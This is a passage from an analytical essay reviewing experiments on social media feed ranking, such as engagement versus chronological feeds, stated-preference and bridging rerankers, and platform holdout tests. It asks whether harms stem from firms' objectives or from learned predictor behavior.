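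The chronological feed itself therefore changed. After the experiment, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed with those of people who had not. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher in the first group's feeds. That is about three times the 2.9-point gap between the ranked and chronological feeds of the same person. The estimate comes from a small group and could plausibly be as low as 2.6 points, so the two differences may be about the same size. In either case, the chronological feed that researchers use as a baseline still reflects some of the effects of ranking.

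If the baseline already contains harm from earlier ranking, then H(d) − H(b) underestimates the harm ranking has done over a user's lifetime on the platform. It still correctly measures how much harm would change if the company switched ranking off tomorrow. The null result from 2020 applies to this narrower effect, on Facebook and Instagram over three months.

The evidence for persistence has gaps. The researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, at the end, so they did not observe when people followed or unfollowed accounts. They also did not randomize who followed whom, so they can't tell how much of the change in opinion came through new follows and how much came directly from the ranked feed.

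The comparison between switching on and switching off has a further weakness, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. They randomly assigned who switched within each group, but users had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry. But people who want more control over what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose it, and the researchers had no measure of that trait. Both effects are well supported, but the explanation for the difference between them is less certain.

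Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people stopped using a platform. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Leaving Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. They think these results fit the persistence account because people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. But the same results would appear if the effect came from the people and posts on the platform, regardless of how the posts were ordered.

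### Users who never had a ranked feed

Persistence would be easier to test on people who had never used a ranked feed. Twitter had such a group because, when it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological timeline. It later assigned new accounts to the group in the same way. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline.

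They compared the share of users that a set of tweets reached with ranking and without it. An amplification of 100% means that the share was twice as large with ranking. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained more than its left-wing rival in six of the seven countries studied, and in Germany the difference was not significant. The data are from 2020, so the tilt toward the right predates Musk's purchase of the company.

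Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, and individual politicians' amplification had no significant relationship with their party. So ranking did not simply favor extreme or right-wing politicians. The result for individuals is compatible with the gap between parties because a party's total reach depends partly on how much its politicians' audiences overlap.

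Huszár and colleagues measured exposure and did not survey users about their attitudes, so the study does not test whether years of ranking change opinions. The chronological group still received personalized "Who to follow" suggestions, search results and notifications, and saw tweets shared by users with ranked timelines. If the accounts people follow carry the effects of ranking, as Gauthier and colleagues think, the suggestions alone could have shaped what this group saw. Twitter also used the comparison to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed depended partly on the experiment.

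In the same long-running experiment, the verdict on harm depends on the measure used. Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, found that users with ranking saw such content at a slightly lower rate but saw more of it in total, because they saw more posts of every kind. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, the chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day, and the rate of marginally abusive content was about 8% higher. Together these figures imply that the chronological group saw about a third fewer marginally abusive posts a day (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67).

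The public evidence from Facebook covers shorter periods. In a 2018 test of a partly chronological feed, time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. The average fall of about 20% over three months in 2020 suggests that the effect grows, although the two tests may have differed in other ways. Eckles, who had expected a fall of only 8%, suggests a feedback loop in which people who find less of interest log in and post less, so they receive fewer likes and comments and have less reason to return. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the losses in their own chronological groups lasted for months or years.

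### What the comparisons can attribute

Switching ranking off removes both the objective and the predictors, so these experiments cannot separate their effects. On X, it also removes posts from accounts the user does not follow, except those reposted by accounts the user follows, and this could also contribute to the results.

The loss of news on X, for example, has several possible causes. X's formula may favor reactions that news rarely gets, which would be part of the objective. The predictors may underestimate people's interest in news, which would be learned behavior. Or posts from accounts the user does not follow may simply dilute the news. If those posts made up half of a ranked feed and none were news, news would fall from 27% of the feed to about 13%, even if the ranking treated followed news accounts like any others. That is close to the 11% that Gauthier and colleagues observed.

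The parts of a ranking system can also work against each other. Cunningham and colleagues note that Facebook's ranking in 2020 combined engagement with measures of quality, which could explain why the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content. Predicted engagement may also have increased uncivil content. If these two parts had opposite effects on users' attitudes, the experiment could find no overall change.

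*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) makes the related criticism that a chronological feed changes many kinds of posts at once, so its effects are diffuse and more likely to be mixed. A researcher who suspects that hostile political posts cause polarization would learn more by reranking only those posts.

A chronological feed has a bias too. It favors accounts that post often, because an account that posts twenty times a day gets twenty times as many places as one that posts once. This may be one reason news organizations supplied more than a quarter of the posts in X's chronological feed. Eckles had expected Facebook's chronological feed to show many more posts from groups, and more untrustworthy material that ranking would normally bury. Researchers in India used a random feed as the baseline instead, but random selection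 from a pool of posts also favors accounts that post a lot. Any harm found by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one is therefore relative to a feed that favors recent and frequent posting.

These comparisons also don't measure how ranking affects what people write, a limit that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises for the Meta study. If ranking led people to write angrier posts and both groups saw them equally, the comparison would show none of that harm.

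Researchers can remove some of the uncertainty by building the ranked feed themselves. In an eight-week experiment around the 2024 US election, a team randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds it had designed (Northwestern University, 2026). One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another was chronological. The team knew what its engagement feed was optimizing and could keep it fixed, which was impossible for researchers studying Facebook in 2020.

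## What happens when outsiders rank the same posts by a different goal?

A team that controls a feed can also change its goal while keeping the same users and most of the same posts. Outside researchers have done this by building feeds on Bluesky, rearranging posts inside people's browsers, and asking people which posts in their feeds they wanted. For feeds, these studies are the closest public equivalent to changing the label on the health-risk score. The researchers suspected that people often engage with posts they would rather not have seen.

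### Why people might regret what they engage with

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan turned this suspicion into a model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Their model gives each user two inconsistent sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective (often called System 1 and System 2 in psychology), whereas most models of users assume that people do what they prefer. A user acting on reflection continues only if the next item is worth the time, while a user acting on impulse continues without making that judgment. The platform observes how much the user consumes but not whether the user acted on impulse or reflection.

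In a simplified example with invented numbers, a user opens a video feed and finds the first five videos worthwhile, on average, before losing interest. The user then wants to stop, but after each video has a chance c of watching another on impulse, and so watches c / (1 − c) unwanted videos on average. Compared with doing something else, each worthwhile video leaves the user one point better off and each unwanted one leaves them one point worse off.

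| Feed | Worthwhile videos | Chance of continuing on impulse | Unwanted videos | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 50% | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| More compulsive | 5 | 80% | 4 | 9 | +1 |
| Very compulsive | 5 | 90% | 9 | 14 | −4 |
| More interesting | 8 | 50% | 1 | 9 | +7 |

The more compulsive feed and the more interesting feed both produce sessions of nine videos, so a company that looks only at engagement cannot tell them apart. If it can choose any of the four, it will choose the one that leaves the user worst off. The company already knows the exact length of every session, so better prediction would not help, and the harm in this model comes entirely from the objective.

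The very compulsive feed may also hurt the company, because a user who realizes that each visit leaves them worse off does best to delete the app. Engagement can therefore climb from 6 to 9 to 14 and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that more engagement can make users happier or unhappier, depending on how the content changes. The model therefore shows how a feed could go wrong, but it isn't evidence that any real feed has.

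Lerman points out that quick, emotional reactions are the easiest to predict, which is a reason to expect ranking to favor compulsive behavior. These reactions are also more frequent and come sooner than considered ones, so platforms collect more of them, and people rely on them more when they have too much to read.

Part of this mechanism comes from learned behavior, although Lerman presents it as a problem with what the systems optimize. Suppose a model predicts well which posts will provoke an angry reply but poorly which ones a user will save for later. Its estimates for saving will be close to the average for every post, so they will hardly affect the ranking, even if saving has a large weight. A perfect predictor would give higher estimates to the posts the user would save, which would remove some of the tilt toward quick reactions without any change to the formula.

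Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side attracted especially many comments and reactions, above all Facebook's "angry" reaction. Ranking posts by perfect predictions of those reactions would presumably favor such posts. However, engagement totals also depend on who follows whom and on which posts the platforms had already promoted, so they don't reliably show how each user would react given an equal chance to see every post.

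### Asking Twitter users which tweets they wanted

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten in the ranked timeline and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged the slant, any hostility toward the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

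| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
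| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Ranking made readers feel more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that companies keep the designs that bring people back. They also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, and its labels gave qualitatively similar results.

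People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. Political tweets were the only exception: people wanted the ones ranking selected less than the ones a chronological timeline would have shown. Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking fit people's behavior better than their stated preferences.

Researchers then ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences. Each of a user's roughly twenty tweets scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets formed a new timeline. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked timeline, and more happiness.

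Hostility fell because people removed attacks on their own side, but they kept about the same proportion of attacks on the other. Partisanship fell mostly because they removed tweets by political opponents. The new timeline did not differ significantly from Twitter's in how it made readers feel about either side. If polarization is the harm, giving people what they say they want may do little to reduce it, and could make it worse by showing them more of what they already believe.

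The researchers reduced this side effect by changing how they ordered tweets with the same score, putting those without hostility toward the other side first instead of choosing at random. This version greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. But the researchers chose this second goal themselves, so the ranking no longer reflects only what users want.

### Real answers against predicted clicks

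Twitter's timeline and the stated-preference timeline differ in both the goal and the quality of the learner. Twitter had to predict engagement before anybody saw the tweets, whereas the researchers ranked by answers that users had already given. In the earlier invented table, this comparison is between the cell with 12 toxic posts (engagement objective, real learner) and the cell with 5 (satisfaction objective, perfect learner). It doesn't measure the other two cells. To isolate the effect of the goal, researchers could rank the same twenty tweets by what each user actually liked, reposted and replied to.

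A company that adopted the new goal would have to predict the answers, and its predictions might correlate with the real answers at no more than about 0.2, the figure one platform reported to Cunningham and colleagues. If scores follow a bell curve, choosing the best ten of twenty posts by the real answers raises the average score by about 0.8 SD, while choosing them by predictions that weak raises it by only about 0.16 SD. But a platform selects from a far larger pool, and choosing the best ten of 1,500 posts by the same weak predictions would raise the average by almost 0.6 SD. The larger pool could therefore make up for much of the weaker prediction, provided the predictions are as accurate for the highest-scoring posts as for the rest.

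Even so, poor prediction alone probably doesn't explain what Milli and colleagues found. Random errors would make the ranked timeline a less accurate match for what people engage with, but they wouldn't make its tweets 0.47 SD angrier than the chronological ones unless the errors were biased toward anger. Twitter's ranking also did well by its own measure, keeping people on the site, while choosing political tweets they didn't want. That fits a faulty objective better than faulty learning. However, the ranked timeline could include strangers' tweets, so some of the low ratings may reflect unfamiliar authors.

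A later study of X adds the missing information about what people engaged with. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users in 2024 how much they cared about each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers calculated how closely each person's ranking of the values matched several other rankings, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

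| Ranking compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values common in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking favored among those posts | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but X's ranking favored posts that did not reflect those values, especially for Democrats. In a replication, the match between the ranking and users' values was slightly positive for Republicans (0.04) and still negative for Democrats (−0.20).

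The bottom three rows suggest that a formula rewarding only likes and reposts, with perfect predictions, would show people posts that fit their values. A formula that rewarded replies would show them posts that fit much less well, because people also reply to argue. X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply far more weight than a predicted like. On this evidence, the problem comes less from optimizing for engagement in general than from the weight that people at the firm gave to replies.

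Some of the mismatch may still be learned. Ranking fit Democrats' values worse than even their own replies did, so no simple mixture of their likes, reposts and replies seems to explain the mismatch. This comparison is loose because the figures come from separate statistical models. But Epstein and colleagues also found that engagement across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A predictor that relied heavily on other users' reactions could therefore misjudge what Democrats respond to. The researchers propose a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and X's system learns from those replies to show more such posts.

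They have not tested that loop with an experiment, and only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 labeled engagements they recorded from 149 people were replies. The finding about what X's ranking favors is based on far more data than the explanation for it.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In the summer before the 2024 US election, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested on X whether a different ranking would change how people feel after a week of ordinary use, a question that surveys about single tweets leave open. *Science* published their 2024 paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

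The researchers didn't need X's help because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts X sent to their "For You" feed and passed them to a server. A language model on the server checked each political post for eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. On average, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment.

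The extension pushed all the hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. The experiment lasted ten days, including three days of baseline measurements at the start, and 1,256 people completed it.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
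| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party after the experiment, out of 100 | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed, out of 100 | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Both effects on warmth were barely statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. They went in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes a fluke less likely. But it is odd that they were similar in size, because the first group lost about four times as many hostile posts as the second gained. The added posts may have had a stronger effect, the effect may level off as exposure grows, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

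The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed, and the survey after the experiment showed no lasting effect on emotions. The effect on warmth was still present a day later, but Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether it lasts longer.

The study shows that changing which posts a feed puts first can change affective polarization, even when the users, the platform and the accounts they follow stay the same. The 2020 Facebook experiment found no such effect, perhaps because it used a chronological feed, which changes how much people see of many kinds of posts at once.

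Showing that fewer hostile posts reduce polarization does not show that the pursuit of engagement put those posts in the feed. They could also be there because of a learning error, if X's predictors overestimated how many people would reply to insults, or because users chose to follow hostile accounts. Pushing the posts down would work in all three cases, so its success can't identify the cause.

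The engagement results could help show whether the objective is responsible, because an engagement objective should favor hostile posts only if they bring in engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts, visits or time spent, and concluded that any effect is probably small. They also found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts did no better than moderate ones. Taken at face value, this suggests that a perfect engagement optimizer would favor political posts but would not much prefer hostile ones.

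The experiment was too small to support that conclusion firmly. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, against 4.96% in their control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. Those who saw more hostile posts liked and reposted more than their control group. None of these differences is statistically significant, but a company would consider a one-sixth drop in likes very large if it were real. The data therefore can't show whether hostile posts are worth nothing to the platform or a good deal.

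### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a later, much larger experiment in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They used a similar browser extension to test five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, X and Reddit. They chose two of the systems themselves and the other three through a competition. The analysis covers 9,386 US users between September 2024 and February 2025, each of whom had the same ranker, or none, for the whole period.

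Several of the rankers look for "bridging" posts, meaning posts likely to appeal to people on both sides of a divide or to improve relations between them.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Lower, but not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 SD |
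| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives departed from type | Lower, but not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Lower, but not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics the user cared about from 95 credible outlets | −0.044 SD |

Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, because people felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. The differences between the rankers are too small to say which is best. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points, but the researchers found no significant effect on well-being, empathy between the parties, support for political violence or knowledge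 of the news, even for the ranker that added news.

Stray and colleagues describe the result as similar to Piccardi's 2.1 points. But Piccardi's figure measures only warmth toward the other party, while theirs also includes cooling toward people's own party, so warmth toward the other party must have changed by less than 1.5 points in their experiment. The two experiments still agree reasonably well, given how imprecise Piccardi's estimate is.

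The new result also conflicts less with the 2020 null results than it seems to. An experiment with even the smallest standard error in that study, 0.01 SD, would miss a true effect of 0.027 SD about a quarter of the time. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, offers the further explanation that the Meta studies tested different changes. Showing people less from like-minded sources, for example, differs from showing them posts that both sides appreciate.

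An effect of 0.027 SD is tiny, but the researchers expect it would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranker. The extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people mainly use social media on phones. It also didn't change other users' feeds or the incentives for people who write posts. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but the experiment did not measure how much larger it would be. It did show that the effect can last for months while a ranker is running. Only 3,739 participants answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

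### Less polarization, but a slightly worse experience

The rankers made people's experience of social media slightly worse, by 0.038 SD on an index of four survey questions. The Add News (−0.068 SD) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064 SD) rankers accounted for most of the decline, and both showed people material from accounts they did not follow. The team suggests that news about political opponents may be unpleasant even when it reduces hostility, and admits that it had no chance to refine the rankers with users. The combination of bridging and toxicity ranking reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's experience.

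Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. Together, these changes add up to a loss of about 15 seconds a day. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford points out that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, despite the paper's subtitle, "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement".

The increase on X is the more useful result for dividing the harm between business objectives and learned behavior. If X's feed had perfectly maximized time spent, no outsider could have increased that time by reordering the posts. Either the formula optimized for something else, such as replies, or X's predictors failed to find the posts that would keep people reading. Stafford speculates that X showed so many infuriating posts that users found the alternatives a relief. If so, part of the harm on X served neither users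 nor the company's interest in their time. That part would come from the mismatch between the company's goal and its formula, or from learned behavior, rather than from the goal itself.

This inference has limits. The team measured time only on desktop computers, so some of the increase could be time people would otherwise have spent on their phones. The team also doesn't know why X differs from the other two platforms. One ranker, Diverse Approval, reduced time spent on X.

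Changing the goal brought new learning problems. The team wanted to promote nuanced posts, but the classifier for nuance mostly detected long comments, so they removed it. They also dropped measures of profanity and flirtation that kept flagging constructive posts. If a bridging ranker has a disappointing effect, the idea of bridging may be weak, or the software may be bad at recognizing bridging posts.

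### Working with posts the platform has already chosen

A browser extension can rearrange only the posts that the platform sends it. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, these were usually the top 30 to 50 items, and X's ranking had already selected the ones from X out of a far larger pool. Ranking by a new objective therefore changes only the order of posts that were selected under the old one.

Experiments that rerank only the posts a platform has already selected will usually understate what a company could achieve by applying the new goal to the whole pool. Suppose a platform sends 50 posts and 6 are toxic. Moving those 6 to the bottom protects someone who reads only the first 20, but someone who reads all 50 still sees them. Neither reader sees a respectful post that the platform ranked 400th. The same problem affects the stated-preference timeline, since Twitter's engagement ranking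 had chosen about half of its twenty candidates.

Rankers that add posts, such as Add News, partly avoid this limit. But they change the set of posts as well as the ranking goal, so part of their effect may come from posts that the platform would never have considered.

Researchers who build the whole feed can choose from a common pool of posts. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes the Bluesky experiment, in which William Brady and colleagues compared their engagement and chronological feeds with a third that gave less weight to politically extreme users. The engagement feed amplified moralized, emotional and toxic political content. According to Northwestern University, the third feed reduced that amplification without making people's overall experience worse.

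Differences between the three feeds may still come from how well each ranker predicts, and the engagement feed only imitates a commercial one. Referees raised the second point when they reviewed the planned study, according to Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026). One referee could not tell whether the engagement feed was meant to copy existing platforms or just to maximize engagement. The same referee objected that participants would join an unfamiliar network under anonymous names, without their friends. Another thought that measuring the content of each feed was close to checking that the software worked.

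### Ranking without a trained predictor

Jason Burton and colleagues removed most of the learning algorithm from the comparison. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* (2026) describes their experiment. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted or ignored 72 short posts on six political and social topics. Then 1,000 other people stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again.

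The researchers used the first group's votes to fill the second group's feeds in five ways. One feed showed random posts, and another showed the posts with the most votes of any kind. A personalized engagement feed showed posts that the reader's own political side had approved. A bridging feed showed posts that both sides had approved, and an "intelligence" feed showed posts expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

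The personalized engagement feed left people with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any alternative. The bridging feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases, and the intelligence feed made factual judgments more accurate than the random or engagement feeds did.

This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring how much harm comes from the objective itself. Every feed drew on the same 72 posts, the random feed provided a baseline that didn't favor frequent posters, and the engagement rankings came from recorded votes instead of a model trained on past behavior. But the votes came from other people, so they predicted each reader's reactions imperfectly. The setting was also far from a real platform, where people see hundreds of posts and react in ways other than approval, such as angry replies. The result supports the claim that ranking by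 engagement can itself cause harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm on Facebook or X comes from that ranking.

Readers also rated the engagement feeds as more insightful, even though those feeds misled them. In Milli's study, by contrast, people's answers counted against the political tweets that engagement ranking had selected. Asking users what they want may catch posts they regret, but it will miss harms they don't notice, such as becoming less accurate about the world. A company that ranked posts by satisfaction instead of clicks would still have to decide whether to count those harms.

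## What did firms find when they changed their own objectives, and what did they keep?

A platform can apply a new objective to every candidate post, using its own predictors, and follow users for years, while outside researchers can reorder a few dozen posts for a few months. Platforms have published few of these tests. Most of the known results come from leaked documents or from company executives, who have reason to describe their successes. Cunningham and colleagues collected many of these results, usually as single figures without margins of error.

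### YouTube's two changes

In 2012, YouTube moved away from clicks by changing its ranking formula to combine them with watch time. Clicks fell at first, but YouTube reported that over the long run more people kept coming back. The company had presumably wanted returning users all along, so the earlier clickbait came from a formula that served that goal badly. But as Kleinberg and colleagues showed with a model, watch time does not distinguish a compulsive feed from an interesting one.

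YouTube later lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Three weeks after the change, watch time was down 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group that kept the old ranking. A team judging the change by watch time alone in a one- or two-week launch test would have dropped it.

The recovery may have come from viewers trusting the site more and visiting more often. Or YouTube's predictors may have needed a few weeks of data to learn what tabloid viewers would watch instead, in which case the predictors, not the new objective, caused part of the early loss. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

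### Facebook's holdout without quality scores

Facebook ran a similar comparison in reverse, removing many of the quality scores from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month, this group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, the group was less active than other users. The scores that pushed down clickbait and "ad farms" (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements) mattered most.

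A simple model shows how both results can be true. Suppose removing the quality scores makes each remaining user 0.4% more active but drives away 0.05% of the original users every month. Only the 0.05% is invented.

| Time since the change | Users lost | Change in total activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.025% | +0.37% |
| 1 month | 0.05% | +0.35% |
| 6 months | 0.3% | +0.10% |
| 8 months | 0.4% | 0 |
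| 24 months | 1.2% | −0.80% |

A two-week launch test would approve the change. So would a team whose performance the company measures over six months.

A team that knew about this danger and looked for lost users would still struggle to detect the loss in time. Suppose nine in ten users in the comparison group are still active at the end of the test. Each group would need about 11.5 million people for a gap of 0.025 percentage points to be twice its standard error, the usual threshold for significance. After two years, when the gap has grown to 1.2 points, about 5,000 people per group are enough. The largest platforms could run one launch test on 23 million people, but they could not do this for each of the many changes they try.

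A firm that launches every change that wins a two-week test can therefore accumulate changes that harm users and also cost the firm money. The fault then lies in the launch objective rather than the pursuit of profit, because a firm that pursued profit more patiently would have kept the quality scores. Facebook kept them for most of its users, even though removing them improved short-term results.

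Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who testified as an expert on social media algorithms in New Mexico's case against Meta, said "very short-term experiments" were the common practice at the company. He suggested measuring value over the long run instead.

It is unclear how far the holdout result extends to other harms. The result measures activity, and a harm reduces activity only if it eventually drives people away. Clickbait does this because it annoys people. A teenager who cannot stop scrolling at two in the morning may stay on the platform for years, and those hours would count as a success in a two-year test. Most of the effect came from only two of the scores, so some of the others may have reduced activity permanently. Cunningham and colleagues mention that platforms also keep quality scores for ethical reasons and to satisfy advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press.

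### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook's best-known change of objective was its 2018 "meaningful social interactions" formula. When the company compared users who had the new formula with a holdout group, it found that the formula raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. Changes in other measures, such as whether the feed seemed relevant or showed people who mattered to the user, were too small to distinguish clearly from zero. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the formula and a holdout group that had gone six months without it.

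On the measures Facebook collected, the new objective benefited users very little. These results do not show that the formula was harmless, because any change in what people chose to post reached both groups.

Meanwhile, the company was accumulating evidence that engagement favored bad posts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In 2019, Facebook's analysts found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to rate as low quality on the company's own scale. In 2020, they found that the posts with the greatest reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, were more likely than average to be called "bad for the world" in user surveys.

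In 2021, Facebook removed predicted comments and shares from its formula for ranking political posts. Two other platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they also rank political and health posts differently from other posts. Several participants in their workshop had found that quality and engagement conflicted most on these subjects. Sharing was a particular problem, especially when people passed posts along in long chains.

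The 2021 change altered what Facebook rewarded and did not require retraining any predictors. Some of the harm may still have come from the interaction between the objective and a predictor, because a weight of zero also removes the effect of any mistakes in the predictor it applies to. The cause of the change's effect on political misinformation is therefore unknown, and so is its size, because Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for it.

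### Asking users, and choosing the question

Firms have also added users' stated preferences to their formulas. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts.

In 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the question of whether a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political posts. Over a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%. In a 2022 analysis, the company used a model that predicted whether someone would dislike a post, based on signals such as clicking the X in its corner. This reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10% and raised scores on the "worth your time" question by 3.3%. The two results suggest that predicted survey answers can do some good in a real feed despite their weak correlation with the real answers. But the 15-day test was only about as long as a launch test, so it doesn't show whether the benefit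 lasts or what it costs the company after two years.

A firm that uses surveys to set its objective still controls that objective, because it chooses the questions. Workshop participants found that people answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" quite differently. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the "good for the world" wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. An internal document described the question as a way to support models that demote posts. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change.

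The survey may be a good way to reduce misinformation and easier to defend in public than a company's own judgment of what is true. But people at the firm decided what the survey should find before they ran it, so any resulting harm or benefit comes from the business objective.

Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with users staying longer, but Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence of this link. Better evidence of it would strengthen the case that firms could adopt survey-based objectives out of self-interest.

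### When a firm measures a harm and keeps the system

In the cases so far, the firm chose a formula or a test without knowing all its effects. A different question arises when a firm measures behavior that nobody designed into a trained system and leaves the system running.

According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued in litigation against Meta, the company tested Instagram's recommendations in June 2019 and found that Instagram recommended similar accounts to users who followed minors' accounts. Teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to users Meta called "groomers". In October 2020, an employee wrote in an internal chat that "People You May Know", which suggests new contacts, was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

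Instagram's recommendation system had learned to suggest accounts like the ones a user already engaged with. As a result, it introduced children to predators, though no engineer had programmed it to do so. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the product is "very good at connecting people with interests", including predators' interest in children.

This behavior is learned in the ordinary sense, since nobody at the firm specified it. But most of the harm comes from the objective, because a perfect predictor of engagement would identify such adults' interests even more accurately and recommend more children to them. Improving the model would therefore increase the harm, while a rule against recommending minors to unconnected adults would reduce it however good the model was.

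A firm can also turn a real learning error into a choice by knowingly keeping it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a firm has two versions of a feed. Version A has a faulty predictor and shows 12 toxic posts per 100. Version B corrects the fault and shows 9, but people spend 0.5% less time on it. The firm looks only at time spent and launches A without knowing about the toxic posts. A month later it counts them and keeps A.

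The count doesn't change the predictor's mistakes, and the repair is still to correct the predictor. But the firm has now accepted 3 toxic posts per 100 in exchange for 0.5% more time. People are also optimizing when they choose between finished versions, and what they count when they choose is part of the business objective at the launch level. Once the firm has made that choice, "the algorithm learned it" explains where the behavior came from but not why users are still exposed to it.

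This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on what the firm knew and what else it could have done.

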